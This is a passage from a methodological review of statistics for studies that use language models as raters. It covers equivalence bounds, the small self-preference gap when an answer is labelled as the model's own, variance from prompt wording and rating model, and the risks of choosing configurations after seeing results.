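| Llama, duty, a tenth of the replies | 0.06 | −0.29 to 0.41 | −0.23 to 0.35 | Not shown | Not shown |

The gaps in the first and last rows are both non-significant, but only the first row supports a claim that the gap is negligible. In the second row, the gap is probably real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

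The conclusion depends heavily on the bound. In medicine, patients can help set it. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with lower back pain notice a slight improvement when their rating falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a bound of 5 percentage points because differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for bounds of 3 and 7. Wu and Dreher call 0.20 the smallest difference of interest on a six-point scale without explaining why. The human difference was 0.34, so a model could show half of it and still pass.

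Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for choosing the bound could use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. In studies of people this avoids unrealistic sample sizes, since a bound of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,700 participants per group. It sets no useful limit when completions are cheap, because a researcher could collect enough of them to detect almost any effect. A bound in standard deviations is also unsuitable for a model whose ratings hardly vary, because it would be close to zero in scale points.

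Choosing the bound after seeing the data defeats the purpose of an equivalence test, because any data will pass if the bound is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest bound that its data would pass, but reports it only as a limit on how large the effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. Wu and Dreher say they chose their bound of 0.20 independently of the data, although they did not preregister their analyses.

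All five models passed the test for duty, but the ceiling made it easier to pass. Gemini's mean duty ratings were the same in both versions for silence (1.01), the compliance department (6.00) and the authorities (6.00), and were 5.90 and 5.94 for the newspaper. Ratings so close to the ends of the scale could hide a change in the underlying judgement. Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations found that ceiling and floor effects can bias equivalence tests.

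Averaging over the endings can also hide a gap. Llama's mean duty rating for the newspaper ending rose from 4.89 in the first-hand version to 5.41 in the second-hand version, while people's fell from 4.08 to 3.49. Llama's other three means fell slightly, which brought its average difference back inside the bound. A separate equivalence test for each ending would have shown the half-point change.

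## The same answer under different stated authors: a small, steady gap

Language models rate an answer slightly higher when the prompt names them as its author. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found an average effect of about a tenth of a point on a 1-to-7 scale across 40 model versions. (A version is one release or variant, so GPT-4.1 and a dated release of GPT-4.1 count as two.) The gap is well below Wu and Dreher's 0.20-point limit for a negligible difference, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

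Each model received a proposed answer with a source line that attributed the answer to the model itself, attributed it to another assistant or left the author unnamed. The model then judged whether the answer was correct and gave ratings for correctness, clarity, reliability and confidence. The main analysis uses only the reliability rating.

In earlier sections, models mostly had to attribute a motive, a mind or blame. Here the researchers tell the model who wrote the answer and measure how that affects its rating, so the model never has to work out the authorship. The label that names the model as the author is also false, because Satla and Nagaraj supplied every answer, so a higher rating under that label doesn't show that a model recognizes its own writing.

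### Matching, averaging and subtracting

Satla and Nagaraj first group the replies that one version gave to identical prompts, where "identical" means that every character matches once they remove the source line. Within each group they average the repeated ratings for each source and subtract one average from the other. They then average these gaps within each version, and finally average the versions with equal weight. For version v and prompt b,

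gap_vb = mean rating under the own label − mean rating under the other label

gap_v = mean of gap_vb over all prompts b

gap = mean of gap_v over all versions v

Suppose one version rates four texts five times under each label. For text C, it gives 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6 under the "own" label and 5 every time under the other label, so the averages are 5.2 and 5.0.

| Text | Own label | Other label | Gap |
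|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| C | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| D | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |

Ratings differ by up to four points between texts, but this doesn't affect the gaps in the last column, which have a standard deviation of only 0.12. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 0.06 for the mean gap. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two columns of ratings as unrelated samples, each with a standard deviation of about 1.8, would give a standard error of 1.26. With 40 texts like these, the standard error would be 0.02 with pairing and 0.40 without it, so only the paired analysis could detect a gap of 0.1.

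Miller gives the general formula:

variance of the gap = (variance under label 1 + variance under label 2 − 2 × covariance) / n

The covariance measures how far texts with high ratings under one label also have high ratings under the other. If both labels produce equally spread ratings, pairing cuts the variance by a share equal to the correlation between them, which is 0.998 in the example. (Miller's own example gives a cut of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.)

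Wang shows how pairing and averaging repeats work together on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For two typical models that solve about half the questions, the standard error of the difference is 6 percentage points with neither method, 4 with either alone, and 1 to 2 with both.

This comparison requires paired prompts that differ only in the stated author. An audit of the study's older data found other differences in 41,956 of 43,896 supposed pairs from a separate task about correcting answers. The displayed scores or the order of the options had often changed too, and either change could have affected the reply. In the rating task, the paired prompts matched except for the stated author.

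### Gaps and their spread across versions

| Comparison | Requested temperature | Matched groups | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own minus other | 0.7 | 1,596 | 0.105 | 0.058 to 0.157 |
| Own minus other | 0 | 1,891 | 0.107 | 0.043 to 0.189 |
| Own minus anonymous | 0.7 | 1,598 | 0.058 | 0.001 to 0.117 |
| Other minus anonymous | 0.7 | 1,596 | −0.047 | −0.101 to 0.006 |

All four rows cover 40 versions. The study tested 59, but a version counted only if at least about 80% of its ratings were usable for each source. Several reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, returned almost no usable replies, so the result doesn't apply to them.

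The comparisons with the anonymous label suggest that about half of the gap is a bonus for answers labelled as the model's own and half is a penalty for answers labelled as another model's, although the interval for the penalty includes zero. The split can be very different in a single version. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.405 is almost entirely a penalty, since its ratings averaged 4.335 under the own label, 4.295 under the anonymous label and 3.930 under the other label.

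The gaps at the two temperatures are nearly equal, but this is weak evidence that temperature doesn't matter, because the old records don't show which settings the providers applied. For this reason, Satla and Nagaraj call the temperature "requested".

They publish no table of gaps by version, but we can estimate the spread from the interval, which they calculated by repeatedly drawing 40 gaps, with replacement, from the 40 observed. At temperature 0.7 the interval is 0.099 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.099/3.92, or 0.025. Multiplying by √40 gives a standard deviation between versions of about 0.16 points, which is larger than the average gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of the versions would rate an answer lower when it carried the "own" label. The true share is probably somewhat smaller, because part of the spread is sampling noise.

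The average gap is steadier. Satla and Nagaraj also paired individual replies one to one and included versions with few usable replies, which gave gaps of 0.090 at temperature 0.7 and 0.128 at temperature 0.

Averaging over versions can also mislead, because 44 of the 59 versions come from OpenAI and many are closely related. Suppose ten versions from one developer each have a gap of 0.05 and the only version from another has a gap of 0.45. Weighting versions equally gives a mean of 0.09, while weighting developers equally gives 0.25. Satla and Nagaraj sorted their 40 versions into twelve groups of related releases. Weighting the groups equally raised the gap from 0.105 to 0.130, so the gap was not caused by counting many related versions.

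The interval may be too narrow, because closely related versions are not independent. If the 40 versions were equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the same spread would give an interval from about 0.00 to 0.21.

The interval also does not include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of texts. The 1,596 groups come from about 40 prompts per version, and these prompts are variations on two evaluation cases. A claim about answers in general would have to be tested on other material.

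### Other texts and other labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a gap four times as large. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The prompt called a selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false.

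Chae and colleagues also had ratings of the same selections without any label. The table shows how far each label moved the average rating from that baseline.

| Model | Own label | Other label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.131 | −0.523 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.175 | −0.444 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.147 | −0.386 | 0.533 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.081 | −0.265 | 0.346 |
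| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 | 0.342 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 | 0.298 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

The gap averages 0.43 and is positive for all ten models. Who had really made the selection had little effect, estimated at 0.02 points (p = .689). The ten gaps have a standard deviation of 0.17, almost the same as the spread inferred for Satla and Nagaraj's 40 versions. A spread of that size leaves every model above zero when the mean is 0.43, but probably puts some below zero when the mean is 0.105. Two studies can therefore find equally varied models and still differ in whether every model's gap is positive.

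The direction of the gap also depends on what the model is asked to rate. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall rating by 0.20 points and its novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility rating by 0.12.

In Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, four models rated their agreement with 4,800 short statements on political and health topics, with no source or with one of nine stated sources. Three of the four agreed less with statements when the prompt attributed them to the model itself than when it gave no source. Agreement without a source was usually around 95%, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. This comparison also doesn't measure how a model rates its own answers relative to another model's,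 which is the gap that Satla and Nagaraj report.

When a label names a particular model, that model's reputation also affects the judgement. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), a score for texts by Claude fell from 60% under their true label to 18% when they were labelled "Gemini". Chae and colleagues avoided model names for this reason.

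*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels such as "AI" and "Human" had little effect on how two open models judged fallacies. In one exception, Gemma-4-12B's average confidence differed by 0.17 points between two labels.

### Ratings beside decisions

Satla and Nagaraj also gave the models wrong answers and asked for a final choice, to see whether the stated author affected correction as well as ratings. At temperature 0.7, the models corrected every wrong answer in the matched data under both labels. The result covers 1,073 replies under the own label and 1,036 under the other label, in 209 matched groups from 34 versions.

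Satla and Nagaraj give no interval for this difference. Their method resamples the observed differences between labels, and since all 34 are zero, every resample would also contain only zeros. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in small samples when performance is near 100%, and recommends adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling.

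All 1,073 replies under the own label corrected the answer, and the Wilson limit from the previous section gives a rough lower bound on the true correction rate. The bound is 99.6% if all the replies were independent and 98.2% with the 209 groups as the unit. With the 34 versions as the unit, up to about 10% of similar versions might fail to correct some of these answers.

If models already have a perfect record, we also can't see whether one label helps. Satla and Nagaraj's second test was harder. It gave 41 model versions a correct and a wrong proposed answer to each of 60 public reasoning questions. In one question, a meeting has moved to tomorrow, 10/16/1924, and the model has to give today's date. The wrong proposal is 09/17/1924, which the model can keep or replace with another date. In separate requests, the models rated the proposals from 1 (incorrect) to 7 (correct).

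The table shows the difference between the own and other labels, with 95% intervals. Differences in decisions are in percentage points, and a positive number means more correct final answers under the own label.

| Versions | Rating, wrong proposal | Decision, wrong proposal | Rating, correct proposal | Decision, correct proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 mostly older versions, such as GPT-4o | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.18) | 0.11 (−1.25 to 1.45) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 1.46 (0.40 to 2.71) |
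| 10 versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.14) | 1.48 (−0.99 to 4.25) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.04) | 2.15 (−0.27 to 5.40) |
| 13 versions of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.21 (−0.82 to 1.41) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | 0.42 (−0.08 to 1.05) |

For wrong proposals, the 18 older model versions show the same rating gap as before on new texts, with intervals computed by resampling the questions. In the newer versions, the gap is close to zero or its direction is uncertain, so the effect may not apply to more recent models. The two groups were also run with different settings, so age alone may not explain the difference.

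All three estimates in the second column of numbers are slightly positive. They would be negative if the rating gap carried over into decisions and models corrected mistakes less often when these were labelled as their own. The last column gives some evidence of an effect on decisions, since the older versions kept a correct answer 1.46 percentage points more often when it was labelled as their own, which made the final answers more accurate.

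Other information about a source can change decisions a great deal. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source suggested a wrong answer, and the prompt stated how often that source was right. A Gemma model adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20%, and in 58.6% when it was 90%. The stated accuracy had little effect on GPT-5.4. The weaker response to authorship is reasonable, because a good track record is a much better reason to trust an answer than "you wrote this".

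Position in the conversation can matter much more than a stated author. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let 14 open models without a reasoning mode continue. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (share correct after an error in the model's reply) / (share correct after the same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, close to the average of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The two conditions differ in more than authorship, because the model continues a text that already contains the error when the error is its own, but starts a new reply when the error is the user's. The gap is therefore not clear evidence of a strong reluctance to correct one's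 own work, and Tsui limits the claim to conversational role. Satla and Nagaraj's null result for a source line doesn't rule out an effect of this kind.

Even a large gap in ratings can leave choices almost unchanged. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losving various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −25. Eight of nine models trained as assistants clearly showed this kind of asymmetry. When the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, they gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of gains, so the asymmetry in favour of gains had largely disappeared.

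Marks and Vollberg suggest that the format explains much of the difference. A model rates each sum separately but chooses among several at once. When GPT-5-nano rated all the sums in one prompt, its asymmetry disappeared too. The format may also matter for source labels, because a model correcting an answer can compare it with the other options, whereas a model rating reliability considers one answer alone.

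The practical effect of a 0.105-point gap depends on how close an answer's rating is to the cutoff. Suppose a program accepts answers rated 5 or more, and a model rates a borderline answer 4 half the time and 5 half the time. If labelling the answer as the model's own turns enough fours into fives to raise the mean by 0.105, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60.5%. For an answer that the model always rates 2, the same shift would almost never change the outcome. Obvious mistakes, like most of those in the first correction test, probably also get ratings well below the cutoff.

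Satla and Nagaraj leave two explanations open. The source line may change only the number the model reports, or it may also affect the model's choices whenever the evidence is too weak to override it. To test this, they propose varying how decisive the evidence is and repeating every prompt with each source line. The second explanation is more likely if the source line affects choices more as the evidence weakens, and the first is more likely if the ratings keep shifting while choices stay the same, even on questions that models often get wrong.

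## Ratings of political leaning: variation that more completions do not remove

Social scientists often use language models to rate texts, for example on how conservative they are. A rating depends on the text, the wording of the question and the model. Asking the same model the same question repeatedly does not reduce the influence of the wording or the model.

Solomon Messing measured both in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Four language models wrote replies to prompts about five dimensions of political ideology. Three rating models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then scored 150 such texts from 1 to 5 for conservatism. The question had five wordings, and the temperature was set to 0, 0.7 or 1. Each model rated every text eight times for each combination of wording and temperature, which gave 54,000 ratings in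 total.

### Splitting the variance

Every text appeared with every wording, rating model and temperature, so Messing could estimate how much each of them contributes. Temperature accounted for less than 0.01% of the variance. Without it, the rating in completion k of text i, with wording v and rating model j, is

y_ivjk = μ + u_i + w_v + m_j + (uw)_iv + (um)_ij + (wm)_vj + e_ivjk

As before, μ is the overall mean, u_i is text i's distance from it, and e_ivjk is the residual, the random deviation of one completion. The term w_v is the amount by which one wording raises or lowers all ratings, and m_j is the corresponding amount for one rating model. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, if Gemini rates one particular text as more conservative than the other two models do, that difference is part of (um)_ij.

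For a mean over n texts, V wordings, J rating models and K completions of each combination, the variances add up like this:

variance of the mean = σ_u²/n + σ_w²/V + σ_m²/J + σ_uw²/(nV) + σ_um²/(nJ) + σ_wm²/(VJ) + σ_e²/(nVJK)

K appears only in the last term. The next table applies the formula to the case where a researcher picks one wording and one of the three rating models at random, and collects eight completions for each of the 150 texts. It leaves out the small interaction between wording and rating model.

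| Source | Share of the variance of single ratings | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 72.4% | 17.5% |
| Text × rating model | 12.8% | 3.1% |
| Residual between completions | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| Text × wording | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Rating model | 1.7% | 61.7% |
| Wording | 0.5% | 16.7% |

Differences between texts account for most of the variance in single ratings, but averaging over 150 texts removes most of their effect on the mean. Differences between rating models are not averaged out because only one model was used, so their share rises from 1.7% of the variance of single ratings to 62% of the variance of the mean. Collecting 800 completions per text instead of eight would remove only the 0.3% in the third row.

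The standard error of the mean is about 0.18 points. The ordinary calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the 150 text means by √150, gives 0.085. (Messing treats the rating model as a fixed choice and reports its effect separately, so the published difference is smaller. By that reckoning the ordinary standard error is 41% too small on average.)

The figure for wording is the least certain. Another table in Messing's supplement puts the variance between wordings at zero, with a 95% interval reaching three times the value used here. Messing calls the estimate a lower bound because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as paraphrases of one question, and wordings that researchers wrote themselves would probably differ more. A handful of wordings is too few to estimate this variance precisely. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial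 on rating language learners' replies, four wordings gave an estimate of 0.053 with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

### Intervals that miss half the time

Messing then treated each of the 45 combinations of wording, rating model and temperature as a separate study, and checked whether its 95% interval contained the true value. Ordinary intervals contained it 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that also allowed for the other sources of variation.

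The "true value" here is the mean over the whole design, which may differ from how conservative people would find the texts. All 45 studies used the same 150 texts as the full design, so the choice of texts caused none of the misses. Ordinary intervals are wide enough to allow for variation in that choice, so they would have contained the true value nearly every time if wording, rating model and temperature had made no difference. Their 49% coverage is therefore even worse than it looks. Because the texts were the same, the 93% coverage of the wider intervals doesn't show that they would be right for new texts.

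More completions make the problem worse, because they narrow the interval around the wrong value. Suppose a model's mean rating of a text is 3.0 across all reasonable wordings but 3.2 with the researcher's wording, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Completions | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.70 to 3.70 | 88% |
| 100 | 3.04 to 3.36 | 29% |
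| 1,000 | 3.15 to 3.25 | below 0.1% |

The error from the wording is 0.2 points in every row. With ten completions the interval is wide enough to hide it.

More texts don't help either. One of Messing's simulations made wording, temperature and rating model about equally important. In that simulation, ordinary intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 texts and 5% with 2,000.

Repeated runs of the same prompt can agree closely even when the ratings depend on how the prompt is worded. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, five runs of the same prompt and model had a Krippendorff's alpha between .91 and .94 (1 means perfect agreement), but the mean rating ranged from 2.47 to 3.04 depending on the wording.

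### Ratings and pairwise choices

Some researchers avoid rating scales and have the model choose between two texts. Messing collected another 54,000 answers in this format on the same political topics.

| Source | Likert ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Text × rating model | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Residual between completions | 9.1% | 31.4% |
| Text × wording | 2.8% | 3.7% |
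| Rating model | 1.7% | 20.7% |

In the pairwise format, half of the variance involves the rating model. Using one rating model instead of averaging over three would increase the variance of the mean by 101%, compared with 23% for the Likert ratings.

The order of the texts caused part of the problem with the pairwise comparisons. In a pilot, the models chose the second text about 81% of the time, and Claude Haiku did so 92% of the time. Messing balanced the order in the main study, but the models still chose the second text in 66% of cases. Depending on the settings, Claude Haiku chose the first text in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini in 55% to 71%. Messing left the pairwise data out of the main comparison of intervals because the three models disagreed too much for their average to be a sensible target.

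These results don't show which format is better, because the two sets of prompts also presented the texts differently. In Messing's simulations, ratings and pairwise choices ranked texts about equally well under ideal conditions. Pairwise choices did better when ratings clustered around the middle of the scale or when the scale had few points, but they cost about three times as much per text.

### When the model is the instrument and when it is the subject

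Messing uses the rating models to measure a property of the texts, so if two models score the same text differently, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement can be very large. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores on average.

Stronger models do not necessarily agree more. In a separate test on safety judgements, Messing compared the three original rating models with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The interaction between text and rating model accounted for 23.8% of the variance with the original models and 60.6% with the stronger ones. Averaging over several rating models reduces this kind of error, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

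Most studies in the earlier sections are about the models themselves. If Llama 3 8B attributes more mind to chatbots than Gemma 2 9B does, that difference is a finding, and averaging the two models' ratings would hide it. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* measures how much more strongly models disagree on an item under a neutral prompt than when they simulate a human.

For a claim about one model's own judgements, the term m_j is therefore part of the quantity being measured. Error still comes from wording, the order of questions or options, settings such as temperature, the choice of items and the random draw. For instance, if a model nearly always prefers the second text, its choices are little evidence of its political judgement.

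Messing's Likert data have a standard error of about 0.113 points when variance from the rating model is excluded, and wording accounts for 44% of the remaining variance. Collecting 800 completions per text with a single wording would still leave the standard error at 0.113. Collecting ten per text, two for each of the five wordings, would reduce it to 0.090.

Like any constant shift, a wording that raises every rating equally cancels out of the gap between two conditions that share it. But a wording can also affect one condition more than the other. If ω² is the variance of the true gap between wordings, the earlier formula for a gap over Q items gets one more term:

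variance of the mean gap = τ²/Q + ω²/V + 2σ²/(QVK)

Here K is the number of completions per item, wording and condition. The formula assumes that a given wording changes the gap by the same amount for every item. A study with only one wording cannot estimate ω².

### Eight versions of one instruction

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) used several wordings in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal is an informal variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan immigrants. Seven models rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch from 0 to 100 on six attributes, such as whether the speakers have a migration background. The gap is the difference between the two varieties' ratings.

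The researchers wrote eight versions of the instruction and combined each with three perspectives, in which the model answered as a Straattaal user, as a non-user or without either role. They ran every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, which gave up to 120 gaps per model and attribute.

On average, people linked Straattaal to a migration background 45 points more strongly than they did Standard Dutch. The gap was about 50 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and 18 points in the opposite direction for Qwen3-30B. A study of what each model has learned about Straattaal would treat these differences between models as results.

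Oldenhof and colleagues pooled all the wordings, perspectives and runs to test each gap, and don't report how much the gap varied between wordings. The published standard deviations allow a worst-case check, which assumes that all the spread in a model's gaps came from the wordings, so each test rests on eight independent observations. Claude's gap for migration background would still be about 12 standard errors from zero. Gemma-3-27B linked Straattaal to slightly older speakers, with a gap of 8.5 points and a published p-value below .001, but in the worst case this gap would be 1.2 standard errors from zero. A table with one mean gap per wording would show how close the data are to this worst case.

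Such a table should list the three perspectives separately. Asking a model to answer as a Straattaal user made its evaluation of Straattaal relative to Standard Dutch 56 points more favourable on average than giving it no role. The role changes the judgement requested, so its effect should count as a difference between conditions rather than as wording error.

There is no agreed number of wordings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends at least three paraphrases. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, uses 625 prompts for every item and persona by combining five versions of each of four parts of the prompt. These parts include the item ("Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say") and the symbols for the answers. Each wording also needs more than one completion. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for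 Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that a comparison of single completions cannot separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between completions.

### Choosing a wording after seeing the results

Variation between wordings is more misleading when a researcher tries several wordings and reports only one. Suppose the gap between two conditions is zero on average, but varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The researcher tries eight wordings, collects 1,000 completions per condition for each, and keeps the wording with the largest gap. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, each gap has a standard error of 0.036. The largest of the eight gaps will average about 0.15 points, which is about four standard errors from zero.

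This can happen without dishonesty, because a prompt that separates the conditions clearly can look like a better prompt. With three temperatures and two ways of handling refusals, the eight wordings give 48 possible analyses, and the earlier sections showed that the temperature or the handling of refusals can change a gap on its own.

Messing estimated that someone who tries ten combinations of settings for the political ratings and reports the highest score would overstate the true value by 0.26 points on average. Averaging over eight wordings reduces this error by only 12%, because most of the exploitable variation comes from the rating model. Averaging over five wordings and three rating models reduces it by 46%.

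Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how configuration affects simulated survey answers. Nine models simulated 85 real participants who had answered questions about their belief in a just world and their feelings towards two racial groups. Cummins varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and the grouping of the questions, which gave 252 configurations. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulated data. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but raising the temperature to 1.5 changed this to −0.18.

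Some of that range is sampling noise, because there were only 85 participants. When Cummins split the human sample in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by .24. A second test used 500 respondents and repeated a well-known study of American political attitudes with 66 configurations. The original study found a correlation of .72 between the patterns of association in human and simulated answers. Among the 53 configurations with enough usable answers, this correlation ranged from .23 to .84. Leaving out age, gender and race, which some models refused to predict, made all 66 configurations usable and widened the range to between .01 and .86.

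Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, compared conclusions instead of correlations. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks with five to seven prompts each, always at temperature 0. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with the model's. Even with the best models, the two conclusions differed in about 31% of cases.

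In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction 68.3% of the time. The first figure is not very surprising, since 90 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. The results for single models are more worrying. GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels gave none. Some of these may be real differences that the human labels narrowly missed, because the two sets of labels disagreed most often when the human p-value was close to .05.

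### Fixing the plan and reporting every variant

Preregistration means publishing the plan of a study before collecting the data. For a study of ratings, the plan would list the wordings, models, temperature, number of completions, rule for unusable replies and main comparison. These choices then can't depend on the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering every configuration and reporting the results of each.

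Reporting every variant also helps when there was no plan. In the example with eight wordings, readers would see eight gaps scattered around zero instead of a single gap of 0.15 points. The eight gaps also provide a better standard error. Their standard deviation is about 0.11, and dividing it by √8 gives a standard error of 0.038 for the mean gap across wordings. In this example, that mean would usually be indistinguishable from zero. When there are too many variants for a table, Cummins recommends a specification curve, which graphs the estimates from all variants in order of size.

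A researcher who wants to match human data may have good reason to search for the best configuration. Cummins suggests choosing it on one part of the human sample and testing it on the rest. In the study with 85 participants, the best configuration differed from the human correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. With 500 respondents, the chosen configuration performed much more consistently, with correlations of .88 and .80.

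Preregistration protects less in experiments on models than in experiments on people, because a researcher can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a plan to run the experiment on the next model, which outside researchers cannot test before its release.
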